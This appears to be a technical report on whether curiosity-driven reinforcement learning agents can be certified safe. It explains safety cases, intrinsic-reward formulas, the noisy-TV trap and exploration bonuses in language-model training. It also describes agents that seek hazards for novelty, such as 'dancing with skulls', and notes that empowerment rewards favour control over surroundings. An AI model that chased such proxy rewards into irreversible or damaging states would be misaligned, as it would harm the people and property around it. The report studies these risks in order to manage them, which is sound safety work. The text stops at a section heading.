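# Certifying intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning agents as safe from observed behaviour

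## Intrinsic motivation and what a safety certificate claims

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Designers usually tie the reward to a task, such as winning points in a game or carrying a box across a room. Since the early 1990s, some have added a second reward for novelty, surprise, learning or influence over the surroundings. They call this intrinsic motivation, a term borrowed from psychology. An agent with such a reward tends to head for situations it has not met before. This makes it hard to certify as safe, because people mostly judge a machine's safety by watching it, and they can only watch it in situations they have thought to set up.

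### The learning loop and the second reward

At each step the agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a number, the reward. The growing list of actions, observations and rewards is the agent's history. A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its next action from what it has seen and done. The return is the total reward over time. For a task with no end, Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

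G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

where the discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Learning consists in changing the policy so that the expected return goes up.

The extrinsic reward, or task reward, is the one the designer sets for the task. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines an intrinsic reward as one that depends only on what the agent observes during its lifetime, not on hidden properties of the environment. *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2019) adds that an extrinsic reward comes from a fixed function of the environment that does not depend on the agent's earlier experience. For example, a key in a game is worth the same number of points on the hundredth pick-up as on the first, while a novelty reward for entering a room shrinks with every visit.

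The common way to combine the two is to add them:

r = r_task + β · r_intrinsic

β is the bonus weight, but notation varies between papers, which can confuse readers of technical documentation. Aubret and colleagues put β on the task reward and a separate weight on the intrinsic one. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses λ for the intrinsic part and 1 − λ for the task, so λ = 0.5 there corresponds to β = 1 here. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) allows the weight to decay during training, because a persistent bonus may pull the trained policy away from the best policy for the task.

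Designers accept that risk because task reward is often rare. The simplest way to explore is to act at random, but this fails when reward comes only after a long and specific sequence of actions. The historical example is the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards lie hundreds of steps apart even under optimal play. The best earlier methods without special aids had found about half the rooms. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) added an intrinsic reward for unfamiliar observations, and its best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level.

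A designer could instead give the agent small rewards for progress on the task. Aubret and colleagues object that this takes expert knowledge and often produces unexpected errors. For instance, to reward a robot for each step towards a goal, the designer must first compute the shortest path to it, which amounts to solving the navigation problem. An intrinsic reward needs no such knowledge and carries over between environments, but for the same reason it contains no information about what the designer wants the agent to leave alone.

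An agent has a curiosity drive if it pursues an intrinsic reward for novelty, surprise or learning. An agent without this drive may still gather information because it helps with another goal.

### Three things one might certify

"Is this curiosity safe?" could be a question about a formula, about a finished product or about a process that is still running.

The formula is the reward function, which an inspector can read to check whether it has an upper limit and whether β falls to zero. But the reward function alone does not determine how an agent behaves. Two agents with the same reward function can behave quite differently if they trained in different environments or for different lengths of time. A reward function may also omit something that matters. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents small test worlds that show such omissions. Each has a reward function,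 which supplies the agent's reward, and a performance function, hidden from the agent, which scores what the designers want. In one of these worlds, a box stands between the agent and its goal, and the shorter route pushes the box to a place from which the agent cannot push it back. The reward depends only on reaching the goal quickly, while the performance function deducts 5 points for a box stuck against a wall and 10 for a box in a corner.

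The finished product is a frozen policy, whose parameters no longer change after training. Unless the agent also plans with the intrinsic reward while it acts, that reward has no further effect, though any exploratory habits learned in training remain. A frozen policy is the easiest of the three to test, but its behaviour can still change over time. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) treats a policy as a function of the entire history, and points out that one fixed function can behave one way on histories shorter than 100 steps and another way on longer ones. An hour of tests on a policy with memory may therefore reveal little about how it behaves in its tenth hour.

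The running process is an agent that keeps learning and keeps using its intrinsic motivation. Burda and colleagues observe that the task reward function stays the same over training while the intrinsic reward function changes. Aubret and colleagues conclude that the agent generally cannot find an optimal stationary policy, meaning one that no longer changes with time. A tester therefore has no settled behaviour to examine, and test results apply only to the policy the agent had when it was tested. The formalism of Cohen and colleagues can still describe the whole learning procedure as a single policy over all possible histories, but a certificate for that policy would have to cover every history from which the agent might learn.

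European law already distinguishes fixed systems from those that keep learning. The European Commission's *Recital 128*, part of its online guide to the EU's AI Act, calls for a new conformity assessment whenever a change may affect a high-risk system's compliance. Under Article 43(4), reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, changes to a system that continues to learn after release do not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance, at the first assessment, and wrote them into the technical documentation. A provider can fix the learning rule and the bonus weight in advance, but it is harder to see how anyone could fix what a novelty-seeking agent will learn, since that depends on what it finds. In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has released for comment a version of its concept paper on AI that extends the technical guidance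 to reinforcement learning.

### The parts of a certificate

In this report, a certificate is a claim that a named system causes a named harm with at most a stated probability in stated contexts, along with the evidence for the claim and the confidence it deserves. The closest established practice is the safety case, used in nuclear power and aviation. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given operational context. The developer bears the burden of proof, so a system counts as unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise. Critics say safety cases can create false assurance, and Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence on how well they work, although most practitioners think they are effective.

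Suppose a company wants to run a curiosity-trained cleaning robot in a hospital at night. The robot's safety certificate might state, with 95% confidence, that version 4.1 of the policy, with frozen parameters, has at most a one-in-a-million chance of injuring a person per night shift on the three wards the company has mapped.

The certificate includes a version number because further training produces a different policy. Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case that allows a stated margin for later improvements and requires a new case once the system has used up that margin.

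A safety certificate has to specify the harm it covers. A bound on injuries, for example, does not limit how often a robot floods a bathroom. *Safety Cases* (2024) recommends replacing the vague promise that a system "won't cause a catastrophe" with concrete outcomes that an argument can address one at a time.

A safety certificate applies only in certain contexts. A context is a situation the agent can be in, including its history so far and the actions open to it. The top-level claim in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) opens with the condition that the system is operating within its defined scope, and *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) likewise treats safety claims about AI as conditional propositions. For most machines, the operator ensures that the condition holds, but a curious robot may break it on its own by opening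 the door to a fourth ward outside that scope. The certificate then no longer applies, though it is not false.

The two remaining numbers are easy to confuse. The probability bound of one in a million per shift is a claim about the robot, while the 95% is the level of confidence in the argument. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) explains the difference with a weather forecast. If a forecaster predicts sunshine for tomorrow, and past records show that such predictions fail one time in twenty, the resulting 95% measures how far to trust the forecasting, even if the forecast is itself a probability. A developer can trade one number against the other, because a weaker claim about the system usually justifies more confidence.

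High confidence in a safety case is hard to reach. Barrett and colleagues found that 95% confidence in a fragment of a cyber misuse safety case, with only seven components, required about 99.3% confidence in each component (0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95). The calculation assumes that the components are independent and that the argument needs all of them. Several separate arguments for the same claim might make high confidence easier to reach.

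By itself, a test log supports only a statement about the past, such as "the robot injured nobody during 100 night shifts on these wards". The certificate is a claim that injury is improbable on those wards, including on shifts that nobody has watched. If the true chance of an injury were one in a thousand per shift, a thousand times the certified bound, the robot would still complete 100 independent shifts without an injury about 90% of the time. Inferring the bound from the log requires enough trials and a reason to think that future shifts will resemble the tested ones. Leike and colleagues note that a test environment usually differs noticeably from the place of deployment.

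An agent that still learns from a novelty reward meets new contexts even in an identical building. On the first night, every corridor is new. By the five-hundredth, the agent earns almost no intrinsic reward from the corridors, and an unopened cupboard may offer the largest reward on the ward. The observed contexts, those in which someone has recorded the agent's behaviour, include the early nights but perhaps none of the late ones.

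### Recoverable and irreversible mistakes

How much these gaps matter depends on how serious the consequences of a single mistake are. In an ergodic environment, the agent can reach every state from every other state, just as a visitor who takes a wrong turn in a town with connected streets can always walk back. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) gives a non-ergodic example, in which a skier goes down a slope into a valley with no lift. The valley floor is an irreversible state, one from which the agent cannot return to where it was. A crashed helicopter is also in an irreversible state.

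Much of the theory of exploration assumes ergodic environments because an agent that can undo every mistake can simply favour the states it has visited least, and no failed experiment prevents it from doing well later. Without that assumption or some substitute, the theory's guarantees no longer hold. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) shows why with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". An agent faces two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and no prior observation tells them apart. Ignoring either action could mean missing the high reward, and trying either could trap the agent in low reward, so no algorithm can guarantee high reward.

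Theorists have several ways around this. They may periodically return the agent to its starting point, or assume that it can always get back there. Plaut and colleagues also describe comparing the agent only with the best that anyone could do from the state it has reached. An agent in Hell meets that standard whatever it does, because every action there is equally bad.

Moldovan and Abbeel complain that authors present ergodicity as a harmless technicality when it rarely holds in interesting practical problems. Cohen and colleagues go further, arguing that an algorithm designed for the wrong kind of noise often performs only slightly worse, whereas one designed on the assumption that every mistake is recoverable may fail catastrophically, because that assumption rules out catastrophe.

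In a simulator, the assumption that mistakes can be undone can be true. Burda and colleagues argue that an agent's estimate of future intrinsic reward should include reward earned after "game over". They give the example of a player who tries a difficult manoeuvre to reach a suspected secret room. If she fails, she loses only the time it takes to replay familiar parts. This is a sensible way to value risk in a game that restarts, but a robot that valued risk the same way in a hospital would treat its own destruction, or a patient's injury, as a delay. Its training record could be very long and still include no mistakes with permanent consequences.

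A curiosity drive directs an agent towards unfamiliar situations, where the record of its behaviour is thin or empty, and the agent may be unable to reverse the effects of entering some of them. Testers can hardly fill this gap by letting the agent try everything, since some of the missing observations would be of accidents that testing is meant to prevent. The record therefore needs further evidence added to it before it can support a safety certificate for such a drive.

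## How the main intrinsic rewards are computed and what they favour

The reward formula may provide further evidence. Formulas called "curiosity" reward different things, from rare observations to control over the surroundings. They also differ in whether the reward fades as the agent gains experience. A fading reward pushes the agent to move on, while one that never fades may keep the agent in one spot for as long as it runs.

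### Counting visits

The simplest intrinsic reward needs only a tally, N(s), of the agent's earlier visits to each state s. A common formula is

r = 1/√(N(s) + 1)

so a cleaning robot would earn 1 for its first visit to a storeroom, 0.5 for its fourth and 0.1 for its hundredth. Burda and colleagues also mention a steeper version, 1/n, where n is the visit count. With the square root, each single reward fades towards zero but the total has no ceiling. A hundred visits to the same storeroom bring about 18.6 in all, and the sum keeps growing roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of visits.

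A tally is little use to a robot with a camera, which almost never receives exactly the same image twice. Pseudo-counts get round this with a probability model of what the agent observes. If the model gives an observation the probability ρ beforehand and ρ′ after seeing it once more, the pseudo-count is

N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ)

Seeing a familiar observation again barely changes the probability the model assigns to it, so the denominator is small and the pseudo-count is large. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) uses a model with four possible labels, each starting with a count of one. The first sighting of a label raises its probability from 1/4 to 2/5, which gives a pseudo-count of 1 and a reward of 1. An immediate second sighting raises it from 2/5 to 1/2, which gives a pseudo-count of 2 and a reward of about 0.71. In this model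 N̂ always equals N + 1, so the result is the plain count bonus again. That equality is not guaranteed for images, where what counts as new depends on which images the model treats as alike. A model that hardly distinguishes an empty bed from an occupied one might give a ward full of patients the same count as a ward the robot has already cleaned.

### Prediction error

An agent can also earn reward for predicting badly. The inputs are the current observation xₜ, the action aₜ and the next observation xₜ₊₁. An encoder φ turns each observation into a list of numbers, its features, and a model f predicts the features of the next observation. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, use the squared distance between the prediction and the outcome:

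r = ‖f(xₜ, aₜ) − φ(xₜ₊₁)‖²

If f predicts the features (0.2, 0.9) and the outcome is (0.5, 0.5), the reward is 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25. After practice, the prediction might be (0.4, 0.6), which reduces the reward to 0.02. The reward therefore fades wherever the agent can learn to predict the outcome.

The encoder determines which errors count. With raw pixels, small and irrelevant details can dominate the error, and agents trained on them did badly in every environment where Burda and colleagues compared encoders. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) introduced a widely used alternative, the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, which trains an inverse model and a forward model. The inverse model predicts which action the agent took between two successive observations from their features. The forward model predicts the features of the second observation from the action and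 the features of the first, and its error is the reward. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning based Low-Level Flight Control* (2023) writes the forward model's training loss as half the squared distance, so the example above would give a loss of 0.125. Because the encoder learns from the inverse task, it tends to keep whatever the agent's actions change and drop the rest, such as leaves moving outside a window.

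Burda and colleagues trained agents with prediction error as the only reward in 54 simulated environments, 48 of them Atari games. Agents with inverse-dynamics features collected more game points than a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games, and agents with random features, which come from an untrained network with fixed parameters, did so in 70%. The researchers suggest that game designers lay out novelty along the path they want players to follow. In a few games the curious agent did worse than random play, because points had little to do with novelty or because the agent explored poorly.

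The agents also learned to avoid dying, though they received no penalty for it and no signal that a game had ended. Death sent them back to the start, which they could already predict well, so dying earned them little reward. The same formula would give an agent no reason to stay alive if it found the consequences of dying hard to predict.

### Attraction to noise

A reward based on prediction error does not fade when the outcome is random. Suppose a coin toss produces the feature 0 or 1 with equal chance. The best possible prediction is 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 on every toss. The reward can also persist when the outcome is not random, if the model is too weak to predict it or the agent cannot see what causes it.

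Researchers had discussed this as a thought experiment, the "noisy TV", in which a curious agent comes across a television showing static and stays in front of it. Burda and colleagues implemented it using a simulated three-dimensional maze of nine rooms, in which the agent could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal and received a task reward of 1 for reaching it and 0 otherwise. It did not find the goal in any trial with the task reward alone, but typically learned to reach it every time when a curiosity reward was added.

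The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically with both encoders they tried, random features and inverse-dynamics features, though in long enough runs the agent sometimes ended up reaching the goal consistently. The paper shows the learning curves but does not quantify the slowdown. The researchers had not noticed this effect in their game experiments and designed the maze to produce it.

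Two months later, Burda and colleagues reported a related case that did not involve a television. In their work on random network distillation, they trained a comparison agent on Montezuma's Revenge with a reward for errors in predicting the next observation. The game used "sticky actions", which sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random, so near a doorway the agent could not tell whether one more step would take it into the next room. It ended up going back and forth between two rooms. Its final mean score was 400, against 8,152 for the agent trained with random network distillation. The two scores may come from different types of policy network, but the comparison agent also did significantly worse when both agents used the same type.

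This 2018 experiment tested plain prediction error, so it is a poor guide to agents with a different intrinsic reward. It does show that an agent strongly driven to seek surprise can look harmless, because an agent stuck in a doorway does not go anywhere new.

### Remedies for noise

Random network distillation, the reward with which that paper made progress on Montezuma's Revenge, changes what the agent has to predict. One neural network, the target f, starts with random parameters and never changes. A second network, the predictor f̂, trains on the agent's observations to reproduce the target's output, and the reward is its error:

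r = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

If the target's output for a new room is 0.8 and the predictor's is 0.3, the agent earns the squared difference, 0.25. After more visits the predictor's output might reach 0.75, and the reward would fall to 0.0025. Burda and colleagues checked that the error tracks novelty by training predictors on images of handwritten digits, mostly zeros with a varying number of examples of one other digit. Predictors that had seen more examples of the other digit had smaller errors on new images of it.

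The paper separates four causes of prediction error: too few similar examples, randomness in the target, a model that lacks the necessary information or capacity, and a training process that fails to find the best fit. Only the first indicates novelty. A fixed target has no randomness, which removes the second cause, and the designer can remove the third by choosing a target that the predictor is able to match. However, an agent watching a screen that kept showing pictures unlike any before would, in principle, keep earning reward until the predictor had learned to generalise to them.

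Burda and colleagues divide the raw error by a running estimate of how much the intrinsic return varies, to keep the reward on a consistent scale across games and over time. The size of the reward at any moment therefore depends on the agent's past as well as on the formula and β.

Inverse-dynamics features are another, disputed remedy. *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2022) argues that an agent with such features gets no reward for reaching inherently unpredictable states, because training does not push the encoder to represent anything the agent cannot affect. That may hold for static on a screen across the room, but the features failed with the television in the maze because the agent's own action changed the channel. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) draws the same distinction and proposes estimating aleatoric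 uncertainty, the part due to chance, which no amount of data removes. It also reports that count-based rewards reliably avoided noisy televisions in small grid worlds, though counting is not feasible in many environments with a large number of distinct states.

The oldest remedy in that account is learning progress, which rewards an improvement in prediction instead of the error itself:

r = error of the old model − error of the updated model

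An agent whose error on a door mechanism drops from 0.25 to 0.20 earns 0.05, the size of the drop. On the coin toss, where there is nothing to learn, the error stays at 0.25 and the agent earns nothing. On learnable tasks, the reward fades once the agent has nothing left to learn. Burda and colleagues consider such rewards computationally demanding and hard to scale up.

Compression progress, a closely related reward, measures how many fewer bits the updated model needs to describe everything the agent has recorded so far. An update that shortens the description from 1,000 bits to 940 earns a reward of 60. Viteri and colleagues found a limit to this reward that remains even with unlimited computing power. In their example, one button reveals an unknown fact about the world, another reveals the result of a coin toss, and every later observation repeats the first. A compressor with no information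 about which button is which compresses both kinds of record equally well. For any such compressor, at least one way of wiring the buttons lets an agent earn the highest possible reward by pressing the coin-toss button.

### Information gain

Information gain rewards changes in what the agent believes. The designer specifies a set of possible worlds and a prior, the probability of each before the agent has seen anything. As observations come in, the agent updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. If world Q had probability q(Q) before an observation and p(Q) after it, the reward in bits is

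r = Σ p(Q) log₂ (p(Q)/q(Q))

with the sum running over all possible worlds. A robot that thinks a cupboard equally likely to be locked or unlocked earns exactly 1 bit by finding out, and nothing by trying the handle again. A fair coin earns nothing either, because tossing it leaves the robot's beliefs about the world unchanged.

Without discounting, the expected total reward is at most the agent's initial uncertainty. If sixteen worlds are equally likely, that uncertainty is 4 bits, and no policy can expect to collect more. The count bonus has no such limit. Computing the reward exactly requires listing the possible worlds and keeping exact beliefs about them, which is not feasible for a robot in a real hospital. Practical methods approximate the beliefs with neural networks, and a bound proved for exact beliefs may not hold for these approximations.

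Several reward formulas exist for knowledge-seeking agents, which value only knowledge. Some closely resemble information gain. One of these, the "Absolute" reward, adds up the changes in probability, Σ |p(Q) − q(Q)|, and can favour learning less. Viteri and colleagues compare it with information gain in a case with sixteen equally likely worlds, each described by four bits. One opening action reveals all four bits at once. The other reveals three of them, one at a time, and rules out ever learning the fourth. Information gain gives 4 bits for the first action and at most 3 for the second. The Absolute reward gives 1.875 for the first action and 1 for each bit revealed by the second, which comes to 3 without discounting. An agent that maximises the Absolute reward therefore prefers the second action for every discount factor from 0.9 upwards.

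Cohen and colleagues also use information gain, in an agent that defers to a mentor.

### Control and variety

Some intrinsic rewards have little to do with learning. Empowerment measures how much an agent could influence what happens next. In the definition that Aubret and colleagues give, the inputs are the current state sₜ, a sequence of n actions aⁿ and the state that results:

E(sₜ) = max I(aⁿ; sₜ₊ₙ | sₜ)

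I is mutual information, the number of bits of information that the resulting state gives about the actions that led to it. The maximum is taken over all probability distributions the agent could use to choose its actions. Suppose a robot stands in a hall with four doors, each leading reliably to a different room. Its position afterwards shows which door it chose, so its empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Its empowerment is 0 if the doors are locked, or if the room it ends up in is random and doesn't depend on the door it chose, so the agent gets no reward for noise it can't control.

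This reward does not fade with familiarity. If the agent computes it from the true dynamics, the hall is still worth 2 bits on the thousandth night. The reward favours states with many options. Aubret and colleagues mention that researchers have used the idea to explain why animals want to dominate a pack and why people want money and status. This drive raises different safety concerns from a drive for novelty.

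State-visitation entropy rewards a policy for spreading its time over many states. If d(x) is the share of time spent in state x, with later steps usually discounted, the score is

H(d) = −Σ d(x) log₂ d(x)

A robot that divides its time equally among four rooms scores 2 bits of entropy. One that spends 97% of its time in one room and 1% in each of the others scores about 0.24. The score belongs to the policy as a whole and does not shrink as the rooms become familiar, so the robot is still rewarded for spreading its time among them however often it has visited them.

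The measure can reward a useless spread of visits across states. Viteri and colleagues give an example with two final states. A TEST action reveals an unknown fact about the world by leading to one of them, while a RANDOM action leads to either with equal chance. Every policy that maximises the score chooses RANDOM and stays where it lands. Each run has little variety, but visits across many runs are split evenly between the two states.

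A method called Diversity Is All You Need, or DIAYN, applies a similar idea to skills. At the start of each run the agent draws a skill label z at random, and its actions then depend on that label. The reward has two parts:

I(z; s) + w · H(a | s, z)

The first part is the information that the visited states carry about the skill, the second is the randomness of the actions under a given skill, and w is a weight. With four skills, the first part is 2 bits if each leads to a different room and zero if they all lead to the same room. As with empowerment, the reward persists as long as the skills remain distinguishable.

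### The alarm environment

Viteri and colleagues constructed a very small environment in which these formulas do not all agree. A machine has an alarm that will ring once after an unknown delay, or never. At start-up, the agent chooses permanently between two modes. In inspection mode, the first observation reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, and the display then switches off. In play mode, the agent does not get this information, but the display stays on. At every second step, it shows a random colour and a digit determined by the agent's choice of button. In both modes, the agent observes whether the alarm is ringing at the steps in between.

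The agent knows in advance how the display works, so playing with it reveals nothing about the world. The agent assigns prior probability 1/2 to the alarm never ringing, 1/4 to it ringing at the first alarm step, 1/8 to it ringing at the second, and so on. Inspecting is the more informative choice. The table lists which choice the best policies make under each reward.

| Intrinsic reward | How the rewards are added up | Start-up choice of the best policies |
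|---|---|---|
| Count bonus | Plain sum over a fixed number of steps, 64 or more | Display |
| Count bonus | Sum or average over endless time | No preference |
| Surprise | Any discount factor below one | Display |
| Empowerment | Any discount factor below one, or average over endless time | Display |
| Information gain | Any discount factor below one, or plain sum over a fixed number of steps | Inspection |
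| Information gain | Plain sum over endless time | No preference |

The count bonus favours pressing the second display button over inspecting because the agent sees only four different labels. After inspection, every observation is a zero except at most two, the start-up answer and a single ring, so the reward for another zero soon becomes small. An active display keeps producing other labels, which have lower counts and therefore earn larger rewards. Over 100 steps, the proof shows that the total bonus is at most 22 for inspecting and at least 24 for always pressing the second display button.

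The surprise reward is −log₂ of the probability that the agent gave to what it then observed. At start-up all four labels are equally likely in both modes, so the expected surprise is 2 bits. At the next step the agent gets 0 bits if the display is switched off and 1 bit for the random colour if it is active. This reward also favours staying ignorant. At the first alarm step the playing agent again gets more, about 0.81 bits against 0.5 on average, because it skipped the answer that would have made the alarm easier to predict.

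The paper's version of empowerment uses only the last observation after a fixed number of actions. The agent has 1 bit of influence over an active display, since it can set the digit, and none over the alarm. Play mode therefore earns an average of half a bit per step, and inspection earns nothing.

The display yields no information gain because its outputs do not change the agent's beliefs about the alarm. Inspecting yields 1 bit immediately. By the first alarm step, an agent that inspects has gained 1.5 bits on average, and an agent that plays has gained about 0.81. With any discount factor below one, earlier bits are worth more, so every optimal policy inspects.

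Viteri and colleagues use a quantity called deficiency to measure what an agent loses by not inspecting. It is based on how well someone could work out, from the agent's complete record, what an inspection would have revealed. Any method is allowed, including guessing, and each is judged by its error in the world where it does worst. The deficiency is the lowest such error. For an agent that never inspects, it is 1/2, the same as tossing a coin. A longer record does not help, because after any period of silence, an alarm that will ring later and one that will never ring have left identical records. If the agent inspects with probability s, the deficiency is (1 − s)/2.

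Even information gain fails when the designer sums rewards over infinite time without discounting. The prior contains 2 bits of uncertainty, and every policy eventually collects both. After ten silent alarm steps, a playing agent assigns a probability of only 1 in 1,025 to a future ring, and this probability keeps shrinking towards zero. On average, it therefore ends up knowing as much as the inspecting agent, so the total reward no longer distinguishes them. The deficiency is still 1/2, because it is measured in the worst possible world rather than the average one, and there is always some world in which the alarm has yet to ring.

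The failure requires infinitely many possible worlds. If there are finitely many and the prior gives each some probability, total undiscounted information gain increases with every strict improvement in exploration. If one policy can learn everything that any other could, only such policies maximise the total. The proof uses the fact that the error in any one world is at most the average error divided by the probability of the least likely world. If that probability is 0.01, an average error of 0.0001 means an error of at most 0.01 in any world. With infinitely many worlds there is no smallest probability to divide by, although Viteri and colleagues extend the result to some infinite sets under further conditions.

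No reward formula can lead an agent to complete knowledge in every environment. In another of their examples, the agent's first action reveals one of two unknown bits and makes the other permanently unavailable. Whatever the agent does, its deficiency for at least one of the bits is 1/4 or more. This is an informational version of the irreversible state.

These results concern exact optima, the policies that would score highest if an agent could find them. They do not describe what a learning algorithm finds in practice, or how much it learns during training. They also compare policies only by how informative they are, with no penalty for damage, so a policy that tests a pressure valve by bursting it could rank above one that leaves the valve alone. A certificate that an agent maximises information gain would also need to specify the discount factor, the time horizon and the possible worlds,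 because without them the claim does not determine even the agent's first action in a tiny environment.

### Exploration bonuses in language-model training

Since 2025, researchers have added similar rewards to the training of language models, usually in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this setting, a model writes out its reasoning on, say, a mathematics problem, and a program checks the final answer. As *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) explains, the model gets a correctness signal only for its final answer, so the task reward is sparse, as in Montezuma's Revenge. Models trained this way often settle on one style of solution too early.

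The older formulas are awkward to apply to text. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) argues that plain counts are unsuited to such a large space of possible answers, and that curiosity modules and random network distillation need extra networks, which complicate training at scale. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) tried counting anyway in *CDE*. They converted each written solution into a numerical summary, sorted the summaries into cells, and treated rarely visited cells as novel. Most solutions landed in the same cell or in neighbouring ones, so the counts carried little information.

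One alternative is the elliptical bonus, which works with a model's internal representation of its answer. If φ is the list of features for an answer and Λ summarises the features of earlier answers, the bonus is

√(φᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ)

The bonus is large when the features point in a direction that earlier answers have rarely covered. If there is a single feature that always equals 1, and Λ starts at 1, the bonus becomes 1/√(N + 1), which is the count bonus. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* uses a bonus of this type.

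*Count Counts* (2025) estimates the uncertainty that accumulates over a chain of reasoning, multiplies it by a coefficient, and adds the result to the advantage, the number that determines how strongly training reinforces an answer. According to the paper, a bonus on every word fragment can lead to aimless exploration, so the method filters the bonus first. In a mathematics task without tools, for instance, it gives no bonus for any Python code the model writes. By June 2026, further variants included random network distillation, bonuses for rarely reached outcomes, and novelty scores computed from a model's hidden states, all listed in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026).

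Dai and colleagues report measured results for two bonuses of their own. The first rewards a model for writing something that it considered unlikely. For an answer o of T word fragments, or tokens, to a question q, the surprise is

B = −(1/T) Σ log π(oₜ | q, earlier tokens)

where π is the model's own probability for each token. The paper calls this perplexity, though strictly it is the logarithm of perplexity. The total reward is

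r_total = r + ωₜ · min(|r|/κ, αB)

Here r is the task reward, ωₜ is the bonus weight at training step t, α is a scaling factor, and κ limits the bonus to a fraction of the task reward.

Suppose that ωₜ and α are 1, κ is 2, and the task reward is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. A correct answer receives 1.1 if the model was fairly confident in it (B = 0.1) and 1.3 if it was less confident (B = 0.3). Wrong answers with the same values of B receive −0.9 and −0.7. The bonus thus favours unusual correct answers and penalises confident mistakes more heavily. It can't exceed 0.5 in this example, so a wrong answer can't receive a positive total reward just by being unusual. If the task reward for a wrong answer were 0 instead of −1, the limit would also be 0 and the answer would receive no bonus.

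The second bonus is based on disagreement between reward estimates. Training often uses a critic, which estimates how much reward a partly written answer will eventually earn. Dai and colleagues gave the critic several output heads, trained each on a different random part of the data, and used the standard deviation of the heads' estimates as the bonus. The average bonus fell steadily during training, much as a count bonus does.

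The experiments used Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with about four billion parameters, and scored it on four sets of competition and textbook mathematics problems. The surprise bonus raised the average score from 48.2% to 50.6%. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 16 attempts rose from 41.9% to 48.5%. The disagreement bonus, tested with a different training algorithm, raised the average from 46.5% to 48.6% with 16 heads but made almost no difference with two.

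The schedule for the bonus weight mattered as much as the formula. Keeping ωₜ constant gave an average of 48.2%, the same as without a bonus, and reducing it linearly gave 48.7%. The best result came from keeping the weight high early in training and then cutting it abruptly, which let the model stabilise.

These gains are modest, and the result tables do not report the spread across repeated training runs. The model was small and only wrote solutions to mathematics problems. The experiments are therefore weak evidence of how the same bonus would affect a larger model, or one that can run programs and act on other computer systems.

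## How curiosity leads agents to harm

None of these reward formulas contains a term for damage, so an agent can do harm while maximising its intrinsic reward as its designer intended. Researchers have observed several ways this could happen, almost always in games and simulators.

### Danger as a source of novelty

Agents gather little experience of dangerous places, because a hazard cuts most visits short and an agent that has learned its task tends to keep away. A reward for novelty is highest where the agent has the least experience. Under the count bonus 1/√(N + 1), where N is the number of previous visits, a cleaning robot that has driven down a corridor 9,999 times earns 0.01 for the next trip. If it has stood at the edge of a stairwell only 24 times, it earns 0.2 for standing there again, twenty times as much.

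Burda and colleagues saw this kind of behaviour in agents trained with random network distillation. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent that had collected all the task reward it could reliably get often began to interact repeatedly with hazards. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. The researchers call this "dancing with skulls" and saw similar behaviour in the game Pitfall!.

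"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" suggests that its agent may keep interacting with dangerous objects because dangerous states are hard to reach and therefore rare in its experience. The paper doesn't report how often this behaviour occurred, and it includes no experiment to separate the effect of danger from that of rarity. A plot of the exploration bonus over a single episode gives the explanation some support. Four of the marked peaks coincide with the loss of a life and eight with a narrow escape from an enemy. Other peaks coincide with harmless rare events, such as picking up an object, so the bonus seems to respond to rarity in general.

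The risky play began only after the familiar task rewards had run out, and that order matters to anyone watching such an agent. A hospital robot might likewise ignore the stairwell while there are dirty floors to clean, then approach it once they are all clean.

Surprise can also make an agent more careful. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) measures a driving agent's prediction error C but does not use it as a reward. The error sets a safety threshold:

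τ = τ_max − ρ(C) · (τ_max − τ_min)

where ρ rescales the error. If ρ runs from 0 to 1 and the threshold from 0.2 to 0.8, a familiar situation gives a threshold of 0.8 and a very surprising one gives 0.2. A lower threshold makes a safety intervention more likely. The same measurement can thus attract an agent to unfamiliar situations or restrain it there, depending on how the designer uses it.

### Caution that depends on the restart

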